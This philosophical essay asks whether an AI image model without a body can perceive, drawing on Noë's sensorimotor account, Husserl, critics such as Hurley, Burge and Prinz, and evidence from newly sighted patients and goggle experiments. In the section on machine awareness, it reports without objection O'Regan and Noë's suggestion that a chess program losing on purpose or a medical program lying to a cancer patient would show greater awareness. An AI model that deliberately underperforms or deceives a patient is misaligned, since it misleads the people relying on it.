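# Can a system without a body perceive? Noë's sensorimotor account and Husserl's theory of apprehension

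## What the question asks: sensing, perceiving and having a body

Philosophers disagree about what a creature needs, besides working sense organs, in order to perceive, and the disagreement now extends to machines. Suppose a person is looking at a white cup on a kitchen table, and an AI model receives a photograph of the same cup taken from her chair. Both can report a white cup with its handle to the right. The person's eyes move several times a second, and if she leans over, the rim changes shape and part of the far side comes into view, none of which surprises her. The model has one grid of colour values. It cannot lean over, and nothing it outputs will change the photograph. Whether the model perceives the cup, or only produces the sentence a perceiver would, depends on what perceiving is.

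Two accounts of perceiving, written about a century apart, give the leaning-over a large role. Alva Noë (born 1964), a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the sensorimotor account with the psychologist Kevin O'Regan in the article *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (O'Regan and Noë, 2001). He extended it in his book *Action in Perception* (2004). On this account, to perceive is to have a skilled understanding of how one's sensory stimulation changes as one moves.

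Edmund Husserl (1859–1938) founded phenomenology, the study of experience from the first-person point of view. His main works include *Logical Investigations* (1900–1901) and *Ideas* (1913). His 1907 lectures on spatial things appeared after his death as *Thing and Space*. He held that sensations become the appearance of an object only when the perceiver apprehends them in a certain way. In *Précis of Action in Perception*, Noë (2006) names the 1907 lectures among the works that anticipated parts of his own view.

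A typical image model has three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model (*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The encoder cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns the colour values in each patch into a list of numbers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that treating a picture as a sequence of patches works very well for classifying images. The encoder then recomputes each list using the others, so the numbers for a patch of white glaze come to depend on whether there is a handle next to it. Google's Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches 14 pixels on a side, which yields 4,096 lists, and averages neighbouring lists to reduce them to 256 (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The projector converts these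 lists into the format that the language model uses for pieces of text, so the image of the cup and the question about it form one sequence. The model produces its answer piece by piece, computing each piece from the image, the question and whatever it has already produced, as *CWCD* (2026) describes for a system that writes reports on chest X-rays.

### Sensing, perceiving and being conscious

Sensation is the registering of a stimulus by a sense organ or a sensor, before anyone or anything interprets it as coming from a particular object, such as a cup. In *Action-Oriented Representation*, Mandik (2005) uses the word in nearly this way, for the information-bearing events that occur where light or pressure becomes a signal, without making any claim about how such events feel. In this thin sense, both a retina and a camera chip have sensations.

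People can perceive more than their senses register, as in Mandik's example of illusory contours. In the best-known case, three black discs, each missing a wedge, sit at the corners of a triangle that is not drawn, and people see the triangle's edges running across the blank white paper between the discs. The light reaching the eye contains no such edges, so the visual system must have supplied them.

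In *Reply to Block* (2014), the philosopher Tyler Burge separates states that merely correlate with features of the surroundings from states that can be accurate or inaccurate about them. Registering falls short of perceiving because it involves only the first kind. A perceiver can be wrong about the cup, but a light meter can't, even when it breaks, because it never represented the cup as being any way at all. Burge also ties perceiving to constancies, which are capacities to represent the same attribute under widely varying stimulation. For example, the cup's rim projects a different ellipse onto the retina from nearly every angle, yet the person goes on seeing a round rim. Burge thinks very simple animals have constancies. He connects perception with anticipation and the guidance of action but doesn't define it by an understanding of one's own movements, which makes his view a useful rival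 to Noë's. On Burge's criteria, an image model that reliably got the rim's shape right from every angle would at least be a candidate for perceiving it.

AI developers often use "perception" and related words more loosely than any of these philosophers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI systems against human abilities, defines perception as the ability to extract and process sensory information from the environment. It states that its list of abilities concerns what a system accomplishes and leaves open how it does so. OpenAI's *Images and vision*, a guide for developers, calls the processing of image inputs "vision". By these definitions, the model perceives the cup. Such definitions are sensible for testing performance, but they can't settle the dispute between Noë and his critics. Noë's conditions, like Husserl's,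 concern how the perceiver arrives at the right answer, and a system could meet the DeepMind definition while failing all of them.

Consciousness is a separate question. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, takes it to be subjective experience, so a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Seeing red, feeling sad and thinking hard about a problem are different kinds of conscious experience.

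O'Regan and Noë offered their theory as an account of visual consciousness, so it is easy to confuse vision with visual consciousness when discussing it. One of their examples helps to distinguish the two. You are driving and talking to a friend, and the car ahead is red. Your brain is attuned to how the view changes as you steer, and some of that attunement keeps you on the road, but you are not attending to the car's colour and don't notice it. O'Regan and Noë say that you lack visual awareness of the red, and that with respect to it you are no different from an automatic pilot. You become aware of it when you start to use it in thinking, planning or talking. They add that a machine would have to meet the same requirement.

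So far this is a claim about what a perceiver does with what it picks up. O'Regan and Noë also suggest that awareness in this sense, together with the attunement, accounts for just about everything that makes up the character of seeing. This second claim is much bolder, and one can reject it and keep the first. Someone might agree that perceiving a cup requires understanding how its appearance would change, and still think that no amount of such understanding explains why there is anything it is like to see one. The vocabulary makes the two claims harder to separate, because O'Regan and Noë reserve the word "see" for cases that include awareness, and Noë's *Précis* moves freely between "perception", "perceptual experience" and "perceptual consciousness".

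The question about the cup is about perceiving. Answering it would not settle whether machines can be conscious, because perception and consciousness seem able to occur separately. Psychologists have evidence of subliminal perception, in which a stimulus that people never notice still influences what they do. Conversely, Chalmers argues that a thinker with no senses and no body could in principle have conscious thoughts, about mathematics for instance, without any sensory experience.

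### The input-output picture

Most people would probably describe seeing a cup and picking it up as a sequence in which they see the cup, decide they want coffee, and reach for it. The philosopher Susan Hurley, in *Consciousness in Action* (1998), called this the input-output picture. Perception is input from the world to the mind, action is output from the mind to the world, and thought comes between them.

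On this view, movement matters only as a way of getting different input. Walking round the table, for example, shows you more of the cup. As Hurley puts it in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015), "changes in output are merely a means to changes in input". Noë compares this to photography. A photographer may have to carry the camera up a hill to take a picture, but the qualities of the picture don't depend on how the camera got there.

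If the input-output picture is right, a creature could in principle lose its capacity for action and still perceive as before. Noë denies this, and his argument starts from touch. When you hold a box with your eyes shut, no single sensation in your fingers is the feel of a rectangle. You perceive the shape because you grasp how the sensations would change if you slid your hands along the sides, and where you would meet corners. Noë thinks seeing works the same way, and that a photograph is a bad model for it. If he is right, the capacity for action is part of perceiving, and a creature without it would have sensations but perceive nothing through them.

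Hurley had a somewhat different complaint, which was that perceiving shouldn't be equated with sensory input or acting with motor output. *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism*, a reconstruction of her view, stresses that she worked with two levels of description. One covers signals arriving at the eye and signals leaving for the muscles, and the other covers a person who perceives and acts. The division between input and output need not match the one between perceiving and acting, and Hurley thought it doesn't, since the same input can go with different perceptions when its relation to output changes.

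An image model is the input-output picture built as a machine, which is partly why the dispute matters for it. A picture goes in, computation happens, and text comes out. On the input-output picture this is at least the right general shape for a perceiver, and the remaining doubts are about quality. On the sensorimotor account the shape itself is in question. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, press this complaint against most current AI: it treats perception as something that comes before action, extracts information and then hands it on. (Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, so it's no surprise that he finds more to like there.)

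### Part of perceiving, or only a cause of it

Noë's claim is constitutive. Coffee may help someone play chess, and some players may be unable to get through a long game without it, but it is only a causal condition, and tea or a nap might do the same job. The rule that bishops move along diagonals is a constitutive condition, because following it is part of what playing chess is. If the players drop that rule, nothing can replace it, since they are now playing another game.

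According to *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism*, the stronger relation holds between perception and agency: neither could exist without the other because of what each essentially is, not because of the causal links that happen to connect them. Which relation holds matters a great deal for the image model. If a history of moving about is like the coffee, training on enough photographs might do the same job, but if something about movement is like the rule about bishops, no number of photographs could replace it.

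Noë's account involves *knowledge* as well as movement. He holds that part of the ability to perceive is a practical grasp of how movement alters stimulation. One could accept this and hold that moving is merely how animals acquire the knowledge, in which case a machine that acquired it some other way would qualify. Noë would resist that conclusion because he thinks of the knowledge as a bodily skill, and he infers that only a creature with certain bodily skills could be a perceiver. Whether a system without a body can perceive therefore probably depends mostly on whether a grasp of the effects of movement has to be a bodily skill.

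The causal and constitutive claims are hard to distinguish by experiment. Suppose an experimenter scrambles the relation between a person's movements and her sensory stimulation, and her perception breaks down. We would expect this whether grasping the relation is part of perceiving or only a cause of it. Hurley saw this difficulty and warned against assuming that features of the causal machinery are also features of the capacities it makes possible. She rested her case for the constitutive link largely on a separate philosophical argument about what gives a conscious perceiver a single point of view.

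### What "without a body" and "still images" can mean

A system might be "non-embodied" because it has no physical body, because it cannot move, or because it has never moved. People slide between these, and the cases come apart quite easily:

| Case | Physical body | Can move now | Has moved itself before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person paralysed as an adult | yes | very little | yes |
| A camera bolted to a wall | yes | no | no |
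| A program steering a viewpoint through a simulated house | no | yes, in the simulation | yes, in the simulation |
| An image model with one photograph | no | no | no |

(All software runs on physical hardware, of course. A rack of servers isn't a body in the relevant sense, because the program doesn't sense with it or move it around.)

The paralysed person is a problem for the view that perceivers must be able to move, but not for the view that they need only understand movement. The simulated house raises the question of whether a virtual body is enough. Chalmers argues that virtual bodies can support cognition just as physical ones do. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether embodiment in AI requires a robot body or whether a software agent with tools would count. The image model has "no" in every column, so it is the hardest case for anyone who claims that a non-embodied system perceives.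 Because it lacks every feature, it is also a poor test of which one matters for perception.

"Static input" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that a system gets one image at the time of use; that it trained only on unrelated still images, so that no two showed the same cup from different sides; or that its outputs cannot change its sensory input. When Rafiee and Sutton describe mainstream AI perception as pattern recognition over static datasets, they are talking about training. But a model that trained on hours of video, with the camera circling one object after another, may still have to answer from a single photograph. A model that receives a live security feed gets constantly changing input but controls none of it. And if engineers put a model trained only on unrelated photographs inside a software agent that clicks, scrolls and gets a new screenshot after each action, the model's outputs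 partly determine what it receives next.

Here, *static-input system* means a system that receives still images and whose outputs do not alter what it receives next, however it was trained. The definition needs a small qualification, because each piece of an image model's answer becomes part of the input for the next piece. Chalmers counts this as a limited form of recurrence, or feedback. But the answer doesn't change the picture. Forty words into its description of the cup, a model like Gemma 3 is still working from the same 256 lists of numbers, and it has no new view of what the cup hid from the camera.

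## How the sensorimotor account defines perceiving

O'Regan and Noë introduce their theory with a story about engineers in a control room who are steering a remote-controlled vessel around the wreck of the *Titanic*. A sea monster gets at the cable and mixes up the connections. Every light and dial still works, but nobody knows which belong to a camera and which to the sonar, and a lever that used to turn the vessel may now open a claw. The engineers can recover by pressing one button after another and watching what changes on the panel. They gradually work out which controls move the vessel and which readings come from the sensors on its hull or its arms.

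On the sensorimotor account, signals from the eye and the skin both reach the brain as nerve impulses, and nothing in an impulse marks it as visual. The two kinds of signal differ in how they change when the body moves. A sensorimotor contingency is a lawful relation between a perceiver's movement and the resulting change in stimulation. Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, describes a simple mathematical version, in which a list of numbers represents everything the senses register at one moment, and each movement is an operation (a matrix) that turns that list into the next one. The contingency is the way the operation transforms the list. Pak adds that this version assumes a world in which nothing changes except through the agent's own movements, and that modelling real senses requires messier, non-linear mathematics.

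The story is an awkward match for the brain because the engineers know that they have a vessel and can work out how to regain control of it. A brain has neither advantage, and critics of the theory have asked what it does instead.

### Rules of the eye and rules of the cup

Some contingencies depend on the sense organ, regardless of what it is pointed at. When your eye turns, the image slides across the retina and distorts, because the retina is curved and samples colour much more densely at its centre than towards its edge. The image expands as you walk forwards, contracts as you walk backwards, and goes blank when you blink. In hearing, eye movements don't change the sound, but turning your head changes the delay between your two ears, and moving towards the source makes the sound louder without altering its pitch. O'Regan and Noë hold that differences like these make seeing a different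 sense from hearing.

Other contingencies depend on the object. Only the front of a cup sends light to your eye. If you turn the cup, the handle goes behind the body and comes out on the other side, and if you back away, the image shrinks. A plain bottle has no handle to disappear in this way, and O'Regan and Noë think that knowing how you could make a handle come and go is part of seeing a pitcher as a pitcher. They took this idea mainly from the brain researcher Donald MacKay, who had described seeing a bottle in terms of how your stimulation would change if you looked up towards its neck or down towards its label.

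The two kinds overlap. For example, we see only one side of an object at a time partly because eyes work from a distance and partly because objects have several sides. O'Regan and Noë admit that their division is somewhat artificial, but they roughly match the first kind with sensation and the second with perception. Their "sensation" is therefore more than registering a stimulus, because it includes how the stimulus varies with movement.

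People who have always been able to see hardly notice these changes. O'Regan and Noë cite a patient, born blind with cataracts, who gained his sight and was surprised that a round coin changed shape so drastically when it turned. They also cite a 1728 report of a boy of thirteen or fourteen who recognised a likeness of his father in a locket but couldn't understand how so large a face fitted into so little room. They then claim that the visual quality of shape just is the set of all the distortions that the shape would undergo if it or the viewer moved. That set is infinite, so nobody could store it item by item, and they suppose that the brain extracts a number of laws from it.

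The coin example supports this claim less well than they suggest. The patient did not know how a turning coin would look, yet he saw its outline well enough to be surprised by it. He therefore seems to have had some perception of shape before he knew the sensorimotor laws, or at least all of them.

### The straight line

The best argument for treating shape as a matter of laws concerns a straight line. When you look at the middle of a long horizontal line, its image forms a great arc round the inside of your eyeball. If you then look at a point above the line, the image falls on other receptors and forms a smaller arc, and the activity in the visual cortex changes from a fat packet to a thin, banana-shaped one. If seeing the line as straight required a faithful inner copy of it, the brain would need a mechanism to correct the distortion and somewhere to put the corrected copy.

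Suppose instead that you move your eye along the line, and that the line is straight, infinitely long and looks the same everywhere. The image falls on the same receptors before and after the movement, so the stimulation doesn't change.

This holds whatever code the nerves use. Let *s* be the stimulation and *c* any rule for turning stimulation into nerve signals. Moving along the line leaves *s* unchanged, so the brain receives *c*(*s*) both before and after the movement. Even if you reconnected the fibres of the optic nerve at random, or crumpled the retina so that the line's image came out wiggly, moving along the line would still leave the signals unchanged. Likewise, if a reading on the engineers' scrambled panel stays the same under one lever and changes under all the others, they can learn something about what is out there, even if they have no idea what the reading measures.

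The brain's code has to keep different inputs apart, because a code that lumped many different stimulations together would show no change even when the stimulation had changed. A line leaves the stimulation unchanged only under eye movements along its length, whereas a blank wall does so under every eye movement. An unchanged signal might mean that the eye has travelled along a line, or that it has not moved. Only a system with some record of its own movements can distinguish these cases, so the invariance is no use to a static-input system, which has one picture and no movements to pair it with.

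A system without a body may still be able to detect straight lines. A program that knows which pixels are adjacent, for example, can check whether a row of dark ones is straight without moving anything. O'Regan and Noë have shown that a perceiver could detect straightness from the effects of movement, without a corrected inner copy. Whether animals do this is an empirical question. In 2001, O'Regan and Noë acknowledged that researchers had not greatly developed the idea that the brain uses the laws relating movement to sensory change to code what it sees.

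### Two tiles that look the same

Size is easier to put into numbers. In a simple camera, a point that lies a distance *X* to one side of the lens's axis and a distance *Z* in front of the lens appears in the image at position

*x* = *fX*/*Z*,

where *f* is the distance from the lens to the image. A tile 10 cm wide, facing the camera from 1 m away, therefore has an image 0.1*f* wide. So does a tile 20 cm wide at 2 m. If the tiles are otherwise alike, a photograph of one is a photograph of the other.

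If the camera now moves 10 cm sideways without turning, the image of the near tile shifts by 0.1*f* and the image of the far tile by only 0.05*f*. If *f* is 1,000 pixels, the shifts are 100 and 50 pixels, a difference that is easy to measure. Anyone who knows the length of the step, *t*, can use the shift, *d*, to calculate the tile's distance, *Z* = *ft*/*d*, and then use the distance to calculate its real width.

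This only works if the length of the step is known:

| Width of tile | Distance | Sideways step | Width in the image | Shift in the image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 cm | 1 m | 10 cm | 0.1*f* | 0.1*f* |
| 20 cm | 2 m | 10 cm | 0.1*f* | 0.05*f* |
| 20 cm | 2 m | 20 cm | 0.1*f* | 0.1*f* |

The small tile with the 10 cm step and the large tile with the 20 cm step give the same pair of pictures. Multiplying the width, the distance and the step by the same number never changes either picture. Without the length of the step, two still images can determine the proportions of a scene but not its absolute size.

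A person who leans over has some sense of how far she has leaned, which the two images don't give her. Someone who stayed still could do just as well with a note on the back of the photographs saying "camera moved 10 cm", or with an object of familiar size next to the tile. The geometry shows that information about movement is useful, but a conclusion about what perceiving *is* needs the further claim that a practical grasp of such relations is part of seeing. O'Regan and Noë make that claim. They say a plate seen at an angle looks round despite its elliptical outline because you are applying, now, your mastery of how the outline would change if you or the plate moved.

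### Being tuned, and exercising it now

The formula for the tiles is as true of a camera as of a person, so the contingencies alone can't make something a perceiver. The perceiver must also be "tuned to" them, which O'Regan and Noë illustrate with a missile chasing an aeroplane. If the missile turns left, the aeroplane's image moves to the right in its sights. If the missile slows down, the image gets smaller. A working guidance system responds to such changes in the way that keeps the missile on target, and in that sense it has mastery of the contingencies of tracking aeroplanes. If the guidance system breaks, the camera still works and the system still registers the image, but it no longer makes proper use of it. On their account, the broken missile has stimulation without mastery.

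They set two conditions for vision. The animal must be exploring its surroundings in a way governed by both kinds of contingency, and it must be actively exercising its mastery of those contingencies. They treat mastery as relative to a purpose. In a fairground ride, good performance by the same guidance system might include frightening lunges that would be faults in a weapon.

On the sensorimotor account, perceiving a particular thing consists in *exercising* the relevant mastery at that moment. Having the mastery isn't enough, because much of anyone's mastery is idle at any given time. You know how cups behave while you are looking at the ceiling, but you aren't seeing a cup. Similarly, a missile might store separate programs for following different types of aeroplane and run only the one it needs.

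"At that moment" has to be read loosely. O'Regan and Noë say that the missile is still tracking the aeroplane when it slips out of the missile's sights for a second, as long as the system is set to bring it back into view. They also say that you don't stop seeing an object during a rapid eye movement, even though the image smears so badly that you get almost no information from the object. This seems right for a fraction of a second, but there is no obvious cut-off. A missile that lost its aeroplane an hour ago and is still turning in circles is searching for it rather than tracking it.

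In a commentary published with the article, the philosopher Robert Van Gulick objected that the missile was a convenient example. Real cruise missiles fly low and navigate by comparing the land below with stored maps. They respond to their surroundings from moment to moment, as the theory requires, but they also use what anyone would call representations. He added that rats learn the layout of a place well before they have any particular use for it, and later use that information in all sorts of behaviour. In reply, O'Regan and Noë agreed that the visual system stores information and that the laws of sensorimotor contingency themselves "must surely be represented". But they deny that having a representation amounts to seeing, since the detailed image on each retina does not help a person see until they use it.

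A missile that is tuned and on target isn't aware of the aeroplane, because awareness also requires using the tracking in thought and planning, as a driver does when he starts to think about the red car in front. O'Regan and Noë apply the same standard to machines. They hold that awareness comes in degrees, and that a machine has it to the extent that it can plan and behave rationally. In 2001 they thought machines had little of it. They would have been more willing to attribute awareness to a chess program that lost on purpose to avoid upsetting a child, or to a medical program that could lie to a cancer patient about his condition. Machines were poor at planning then and are much better now, so for a present-day image model the requirement in doubt is mastery of sensorimotor contingencies.

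Three critics challenged O'Regan and Noë with examples about conscious experience that also bear on perceiving. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio described a ping-pong robot that learns its own sensorimotor contingencies and uses them to win, and found it implausible that the robot had any visual experience. O'Regan and Noë agreed, because the robot was too simple, but said that a more thoughtful and adaptable one would have at least primitive visual experiences. Ned Block suggested that the contingencies for a paralysed and almost completely blind person would be few enough to program into a laptop, which on their account would then see what that person sees, a result he considered absurd. O'Regan and Noë answered that programming the contingencies into a laptop would not give it knowledge of them, by which they meant a practical familiarity with how stimulation varies as the body moves. They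 found it hard to see how a machine without a body could have that familiarity.

So a laptop can contain the sensorimotor laws without having mastered them. This is the theory's most direct implication for systems without bodies, and it depends entirely on what the theory takes mastery to be.

### Whether mastery is a kind of knowledge

O'Regan and Noë say that mastery is practical knowledge, not a stock of facts. Nobody can list all the ways the look of a bulging surface changes as the eye moves over it, but people notice when the usual laws fail. Through new glasses, for example, things seem to distort for a while whenever you turn your head, and a fish tank has a similar effect. O'Regan and Noë compare this mastery to riding a bicycle or tying shoelaces, which people can do without being able to explain in detail how. The distinction comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who argued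 that knowing how to do something cannot be reduced to knowing that something is the case.

Hutto (2005), in *Knowing what?*, accepts much of the theory but thinks the appeal to knowledge ruins it. O'Regan and Noë set out to replace the picture of a brain that builds inner models and consults rules. But they describe the brain as "judging" that an object is stationary, "assuming" that the observer is hallucinating, or "concluding" that an object isn't really being seen. These are things one does with propositions. Hutto says that if the words are shorthand, it isn't clear what they stand for.

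Hutto accepts the laws as descriptions. But a falling rock conforms to the law of gravity without being tuned to it or having mastered it, and he sees no reason to speak differently of the visual system merely because it is complicated and inside the skull. O'Regan and Noë remark that the broken missile still has "a kind of ineffectual mastery". Hutto asks why we shouldn't say that it has a perfectly effective mastery of the other contingencies it now follows. Its behaviour is a failure only because engineers built it to hit aeroplanes. For natural organs, he thinks, evolutionary history can supply the standard. Lungs can fail at their function because they are damaged or in the wrong surroundings, but nobody supposes that they fail because they have forgotten how to breathe.

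O'Regan and Noë could accept a fair amount of this, since they say that mastery makes sense only relative to a purpose. Hutto therefore turns from the brain to the person. According to the theory, to see that a cup is still is to know that its image would shift one way on your retina if you moved your eyes left, and the other way if you moved them right. This looks like knowledge of a fact. Hutto tries restating it as a skill, that of knowing how to move your eyes left to make the image shift across your retina. But hardly anybody has such a skill, and most people never think about their retinas.

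I̶t̶ is doubtful that the rewriting is fair.

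## Evidence that stimulation alone is not enough

If seeing requires mastery of sensorimotor contingencies, someone with working eyes could fail to see even in good light. Noë calls this experiential blindness. Ordinary blindness comes from damage to the eye or to the visual parts of the brain. An experientially blind person has something like normal visual sensation but can't connect it with movement and thought, so she learns nothing from it about what is in front of her. The input-output picture implies that there are no such people, because it holds that seeing requires only a signal and a working visual system to process it. Noë therefore needs real cases in which visual sensation is roughly normal, since otherwise impaired sensation could fully explain the failure to see.

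One demonstration doesn't meet that standard. If you put half a ping-pong ball over each eye in a lit room, you see the same whiteness wherever you turn. The psychologist James Gibson took this to show that light on the retina isn't enough for vision, and Noë agrees. But the ball removes all pattern from the light, so the viewer has nothing to understand or misunderstand, and a camera behind the ball would also record only whiteness.

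### People who gain sight late

Noë's first real cases are people blind since early in life whose eyes surgeons later repaired. When the bandages came off S.B., whom Gregory and Wallace described in 1963, he turned towards the surgeon's voice and saw a blur. He took it for a face because he knew voices come from faces. Virgil, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, saw light, movement and colour but had no idea what they were until the surgeon spoke. Another patient saw black holes and took about a month to recognise them as the windows of houses opposite the hospital. A month after his operation, S.B. could pass for sighted at first, but he did not look round a room when he sat down in it, and he mostly ignored visible things until someone drew his attention to them.

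According to Noë, surgery gave these people visual sensation without sight, because they did not know how their stimulation would vary as they moved. He acknowledges the obvious objection that a blur, or a light like an atomic explosion (as one patient put it), isn't a normal visual sensation, and that years of disuse may have stunted the connections in the retina and visual cortex. He grants that the objection has some force and that a sceptic can remain unconvinced until someone controls for the quality of the sensations.

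Later work has strengthened the objection. In *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, Maimon, Netzer and colleagues (2023) tested eight children in Ethiopia four to six days after their operations. Two of them, boys of 11 and 13, had been born with cataracts in both eyes. Most people shown a different picture in each eye see the two alternate every few seconds. Neither boy did, though each could see either picture with one eye shut. Neither had binocular depth perception when looking along a string of beads, whereas four of the five children who had lost the sight of one eye through injury, only weeks before surgery, did. The boys' results fit David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's finding that early visual deprivation in cats and monkeys reduced the number of brain cells that respond to both eyes. The boys probably had a problem in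 their visual systems that knowing more about movement would not have corrected, at least not quickly.

Newly sighted people can also see more than the older stories suggest. Project Prakash finds and treats curably blind children in India. According to *Restoring Vision through “Project Prakash”* (2013), it had screened more than 40,000 children and operated on more than 400. In the seventeenth century, William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a blind person who knew shapes by touch would recognise them by sight if he could suddenly see. Researchers working with the project tested this with five of its patients, aged 8 to 17, none of whom could make out shapes before treatment. Within 48 hours of surgery on the first eye, each examined a large toy block and then tried to pick it out from a pair. They were right 98% of the time when they felt both the sample and the pair, and 92% when they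 saw both. When they felt the sample and had to find it by sight, they scored 58%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers retested three of them, after five days, a week and nearly five months, and all three had improved markedly without any training.

The 58% score for matching touch to sight seems to support Noë, since the patients' new visual impressions did not let them identify shapes they knew well by touch. But the 92% score for matching by sight alone seems to count against him, because a person who is blind despite having visual sensations shouldn't be able to pick out a block by looking. He could answer that matching one look to another is not yet seeing a shape. I could match two words in a script I can't read, and Noë does compare the patients' impressions to utterances in a foreign language. The 58% may also have a more ordinary explanation. Schwenkler (2012), in *On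 the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, points out that the test is only fair if the patients could see the blocks well enough to form an adequate visual representation of their shapes. If they couldn't, the problem was in their vision, and the result is little evidence of a missing link between sight and touch.

The two boys in Ethiopia did much better on a similar task, matching felt blocks to seen ones in nine trials out of ten. This doesn't contradict the Indian result, because there were only two children with ten trials each, and they weren't tested on the first day, so they may have learned the link before the test. Neither study shows how patients learn it, because they spent those days both looking at things and moving about, and the researchers didn't separate the effects of the two.

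Visual illusions are harder for Noë to explain. Maimon and colleagues cite a study of Project Prakash children who were susceptible to certain illusions immediately after surgery, and the two boys they studied themselves also experienced several illusions of length. The best known of these is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. According to Burge, perceiving differs from registering in that it can be wrong, so someone to whom equal lines look unequal seems to be perceiving. Noë could say that these children already had a little mastery, since even through a cataract the light changes when you turn your head. That may be true, but it would mean that very little mastery is enough to perceive the lengths of lines.

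### Goggles that change the effect of movement

Distorting goggles are better evidence for Noë, because the wearers have healthy eyes and a lifetime's practice in seeing. The lenses or prisms can turn the image upside down, swap left and right, or shift everything to one side. Noë thinks the wearer's sight partly breaks down at first. On the input-output picture, the wearer should instead see a clear world in the wrong position.

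In the 1890s, the American psychologist George Stratton experimented on himself with lenses that rotated the image by 180 degrees. He wore them over his right eye, with his left eye covered, for 21.5 hours across three days and later for 81.5 hours across eight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that his hand kept going to the wrong place and the scene swung about when he moved his head. He continued to imagine things outside his view where they would have been before he wore the lenses. By the end, he could do many things fluently, and the world often looked the right way up.

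In experiments Ivo Kohler published in 1951, a subject called K wore prism spectacles and found that every head movement transformed what he saw. Walls slanted down towards the road, a truck began to bend as he followed it with his eyes, and the road arched like a wave. Noë stresses that the light reaching K's eyes was sharp and full of information, and that only its relation to his movements had changed. Noë accepts that K was not completely blind, since K could recognise trucks and trees. He also wouldn't expect such spectacles to affect colour or brightness, because they alter only the contingencies that have to do with space.

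Noë describes how people recover, in stages, from the effects of goggles that swap left and right. After the initial confusion, an object on the left looks as though it is on the right. The wearer's left hand also looks as though it is on the right, but it still feels as though it is on the left, and if he snaps his fingers, he hears the sound on the left. Then the hand comes to feel and sound as though it is on the right too. Finally, if the wearer actively explores his surroundings, things on the left look as though they are on the left again, although they still stimulate the parts of the retina and brain that things on the right used to stimulate.

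Prinz (2006), in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, calls the claim of experiential blindness clearly false. Wearers never report being blind, and when they stand still they see a normal but inverted scene. If they throw something in the wrong direction, they can see how far off they were and correct the next throw. Prinz explains the distortions by supposing that people constantly form visual images of what is about to happen. When all these images are wrong, objects seem to slip about and leave shadowy doubles.

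Prinz is right that "blindness" is a poor word for this. Someone who sees a truck as bent sees it wrongly, which is different from having sensations that aren't of anything. But his explanation conflicts less with Noë's account than it seems to. Expecting the right view when you turn your head requires taking the turn into account, so a person whose expectations all fail has lost some sensorimotor knowledge and sees less well as a result. The wearer who stands still isn't a clear counterexample either. Goggles fixed to the head change how the view shifts when the head turns, but they have little effect on how it shifts when only the eyes turn. Someone who keeps her head still therefore keeps many of her old contingencies, and on Noë's account she should see fairly well.

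Prisms bend straight lines as well as displacing the image, so K's stimulation may not have been as normal as Noë says. But Noë can reasonably reply that abnormal light can't explain what happened when K took the spectacles off. The light and his eyes were now normal, yet the room seemed to move as he walked, and when he reached for an object he touched air. This happened because K had got used to the contingencies that held with the spectacles on, and these no longer held.

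The end of the adaptation is harder for Noë to explain. He says that vision rights itself, but Stratton came to think that sight stays the same and the *felt* position of the body shifts to match it. If we always saw our bodies a hundred yards away, Stratton wrote, we would probably feel them there too. When he took his lenses off after eight days, the scene bewildered him for hours but hardly seemed upside down. If his vision had flipped, it should have seemed so. Prinz agrees with Stratton and compares the wearer to someone combing his hair in a mirror, who becomes very good at it although the reflection still looks as if it is in front of him. Prinz also cites brain studies that place the main changes in the cerebellum and the parietal cortex, which he associates with the body, rather than in the visual cortex.

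Hurley and Noë replied in 2003 that this would make people strangely ignorant of their own experience, because things would still look leftward to them but come to *seem* to look rightward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the rival theory doesn't require such ignorance. On that theory, the wearer gets used to how things look in reverse, much as scholars get used to reading Leonardo's mirror writing. If that is what happens, a person can acquire new sensorimotor skills while things look the same as before, so those skills can't be the only thing that determines how things look.

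Newly sighted people have also worn goggles. Senna, Piller and colleagues (2022), in *Recalibrating vision-for-action requires years after sight restoration from congenital cataracts*, studied 20 Ethiopian children and adolescents who had been 5 to 19 years old when surgeons removed their cataracts. Without prisms, they pointed at targets about as accurately on average as sighted people of the same age, but with far more scatter. They then wore prisms that shifted the view by about 11 degrees. On a scale from 0 (no adjustment to the prisms) to 1 (complete adjustment), they scored 0.30, compared with 0.69 for the sighted group. A second sighted group, looking through a filter that blurred their vision to match the patients', scored 0.57, so blur accounts for only part of the gap. The patients improved with time after surgery, and Senna and colleagues estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that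 they take about two years to catch up with the blurred group. The children could already see where things were and point to them, so they had some sensorimotor knowledge, but they were still poor at revising it.

### Moving and being moved

Noë says that a goggle-wearer must actively explore to recover fully. The psychologist Richard Held began testing a similar idea in the late 1950s. His participants wore prisms that shifted their view sideways and watched one of their hands sweep back and forth along an arc in time with a metronome. Some participants moved the hand themselves, and the experimenters moved it for the others. Both groups saw the same thing, but Held reported that only those who moved their own hands adapted.

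The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists later studies in which people adapted to prisms without moving themselves. Some were moved by someone else and others kept still, but they adapted so long as the mismatch between where a limb looked and where it felt was conspicuous enough. People can feel the position of a limb more accurately while they are moving it, which makes the mismatch easier to notice. This could explain Held's result without giving self-movement any special status. Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020), in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, still hold that Held's experiments demonstrated a need for self-movement, which seems too strong a claim for prism adaptation. However, the people who adapted while keeping still were adults who had been moving around for decades, so their results don't show whether anyone could first learn to see while keeping still.

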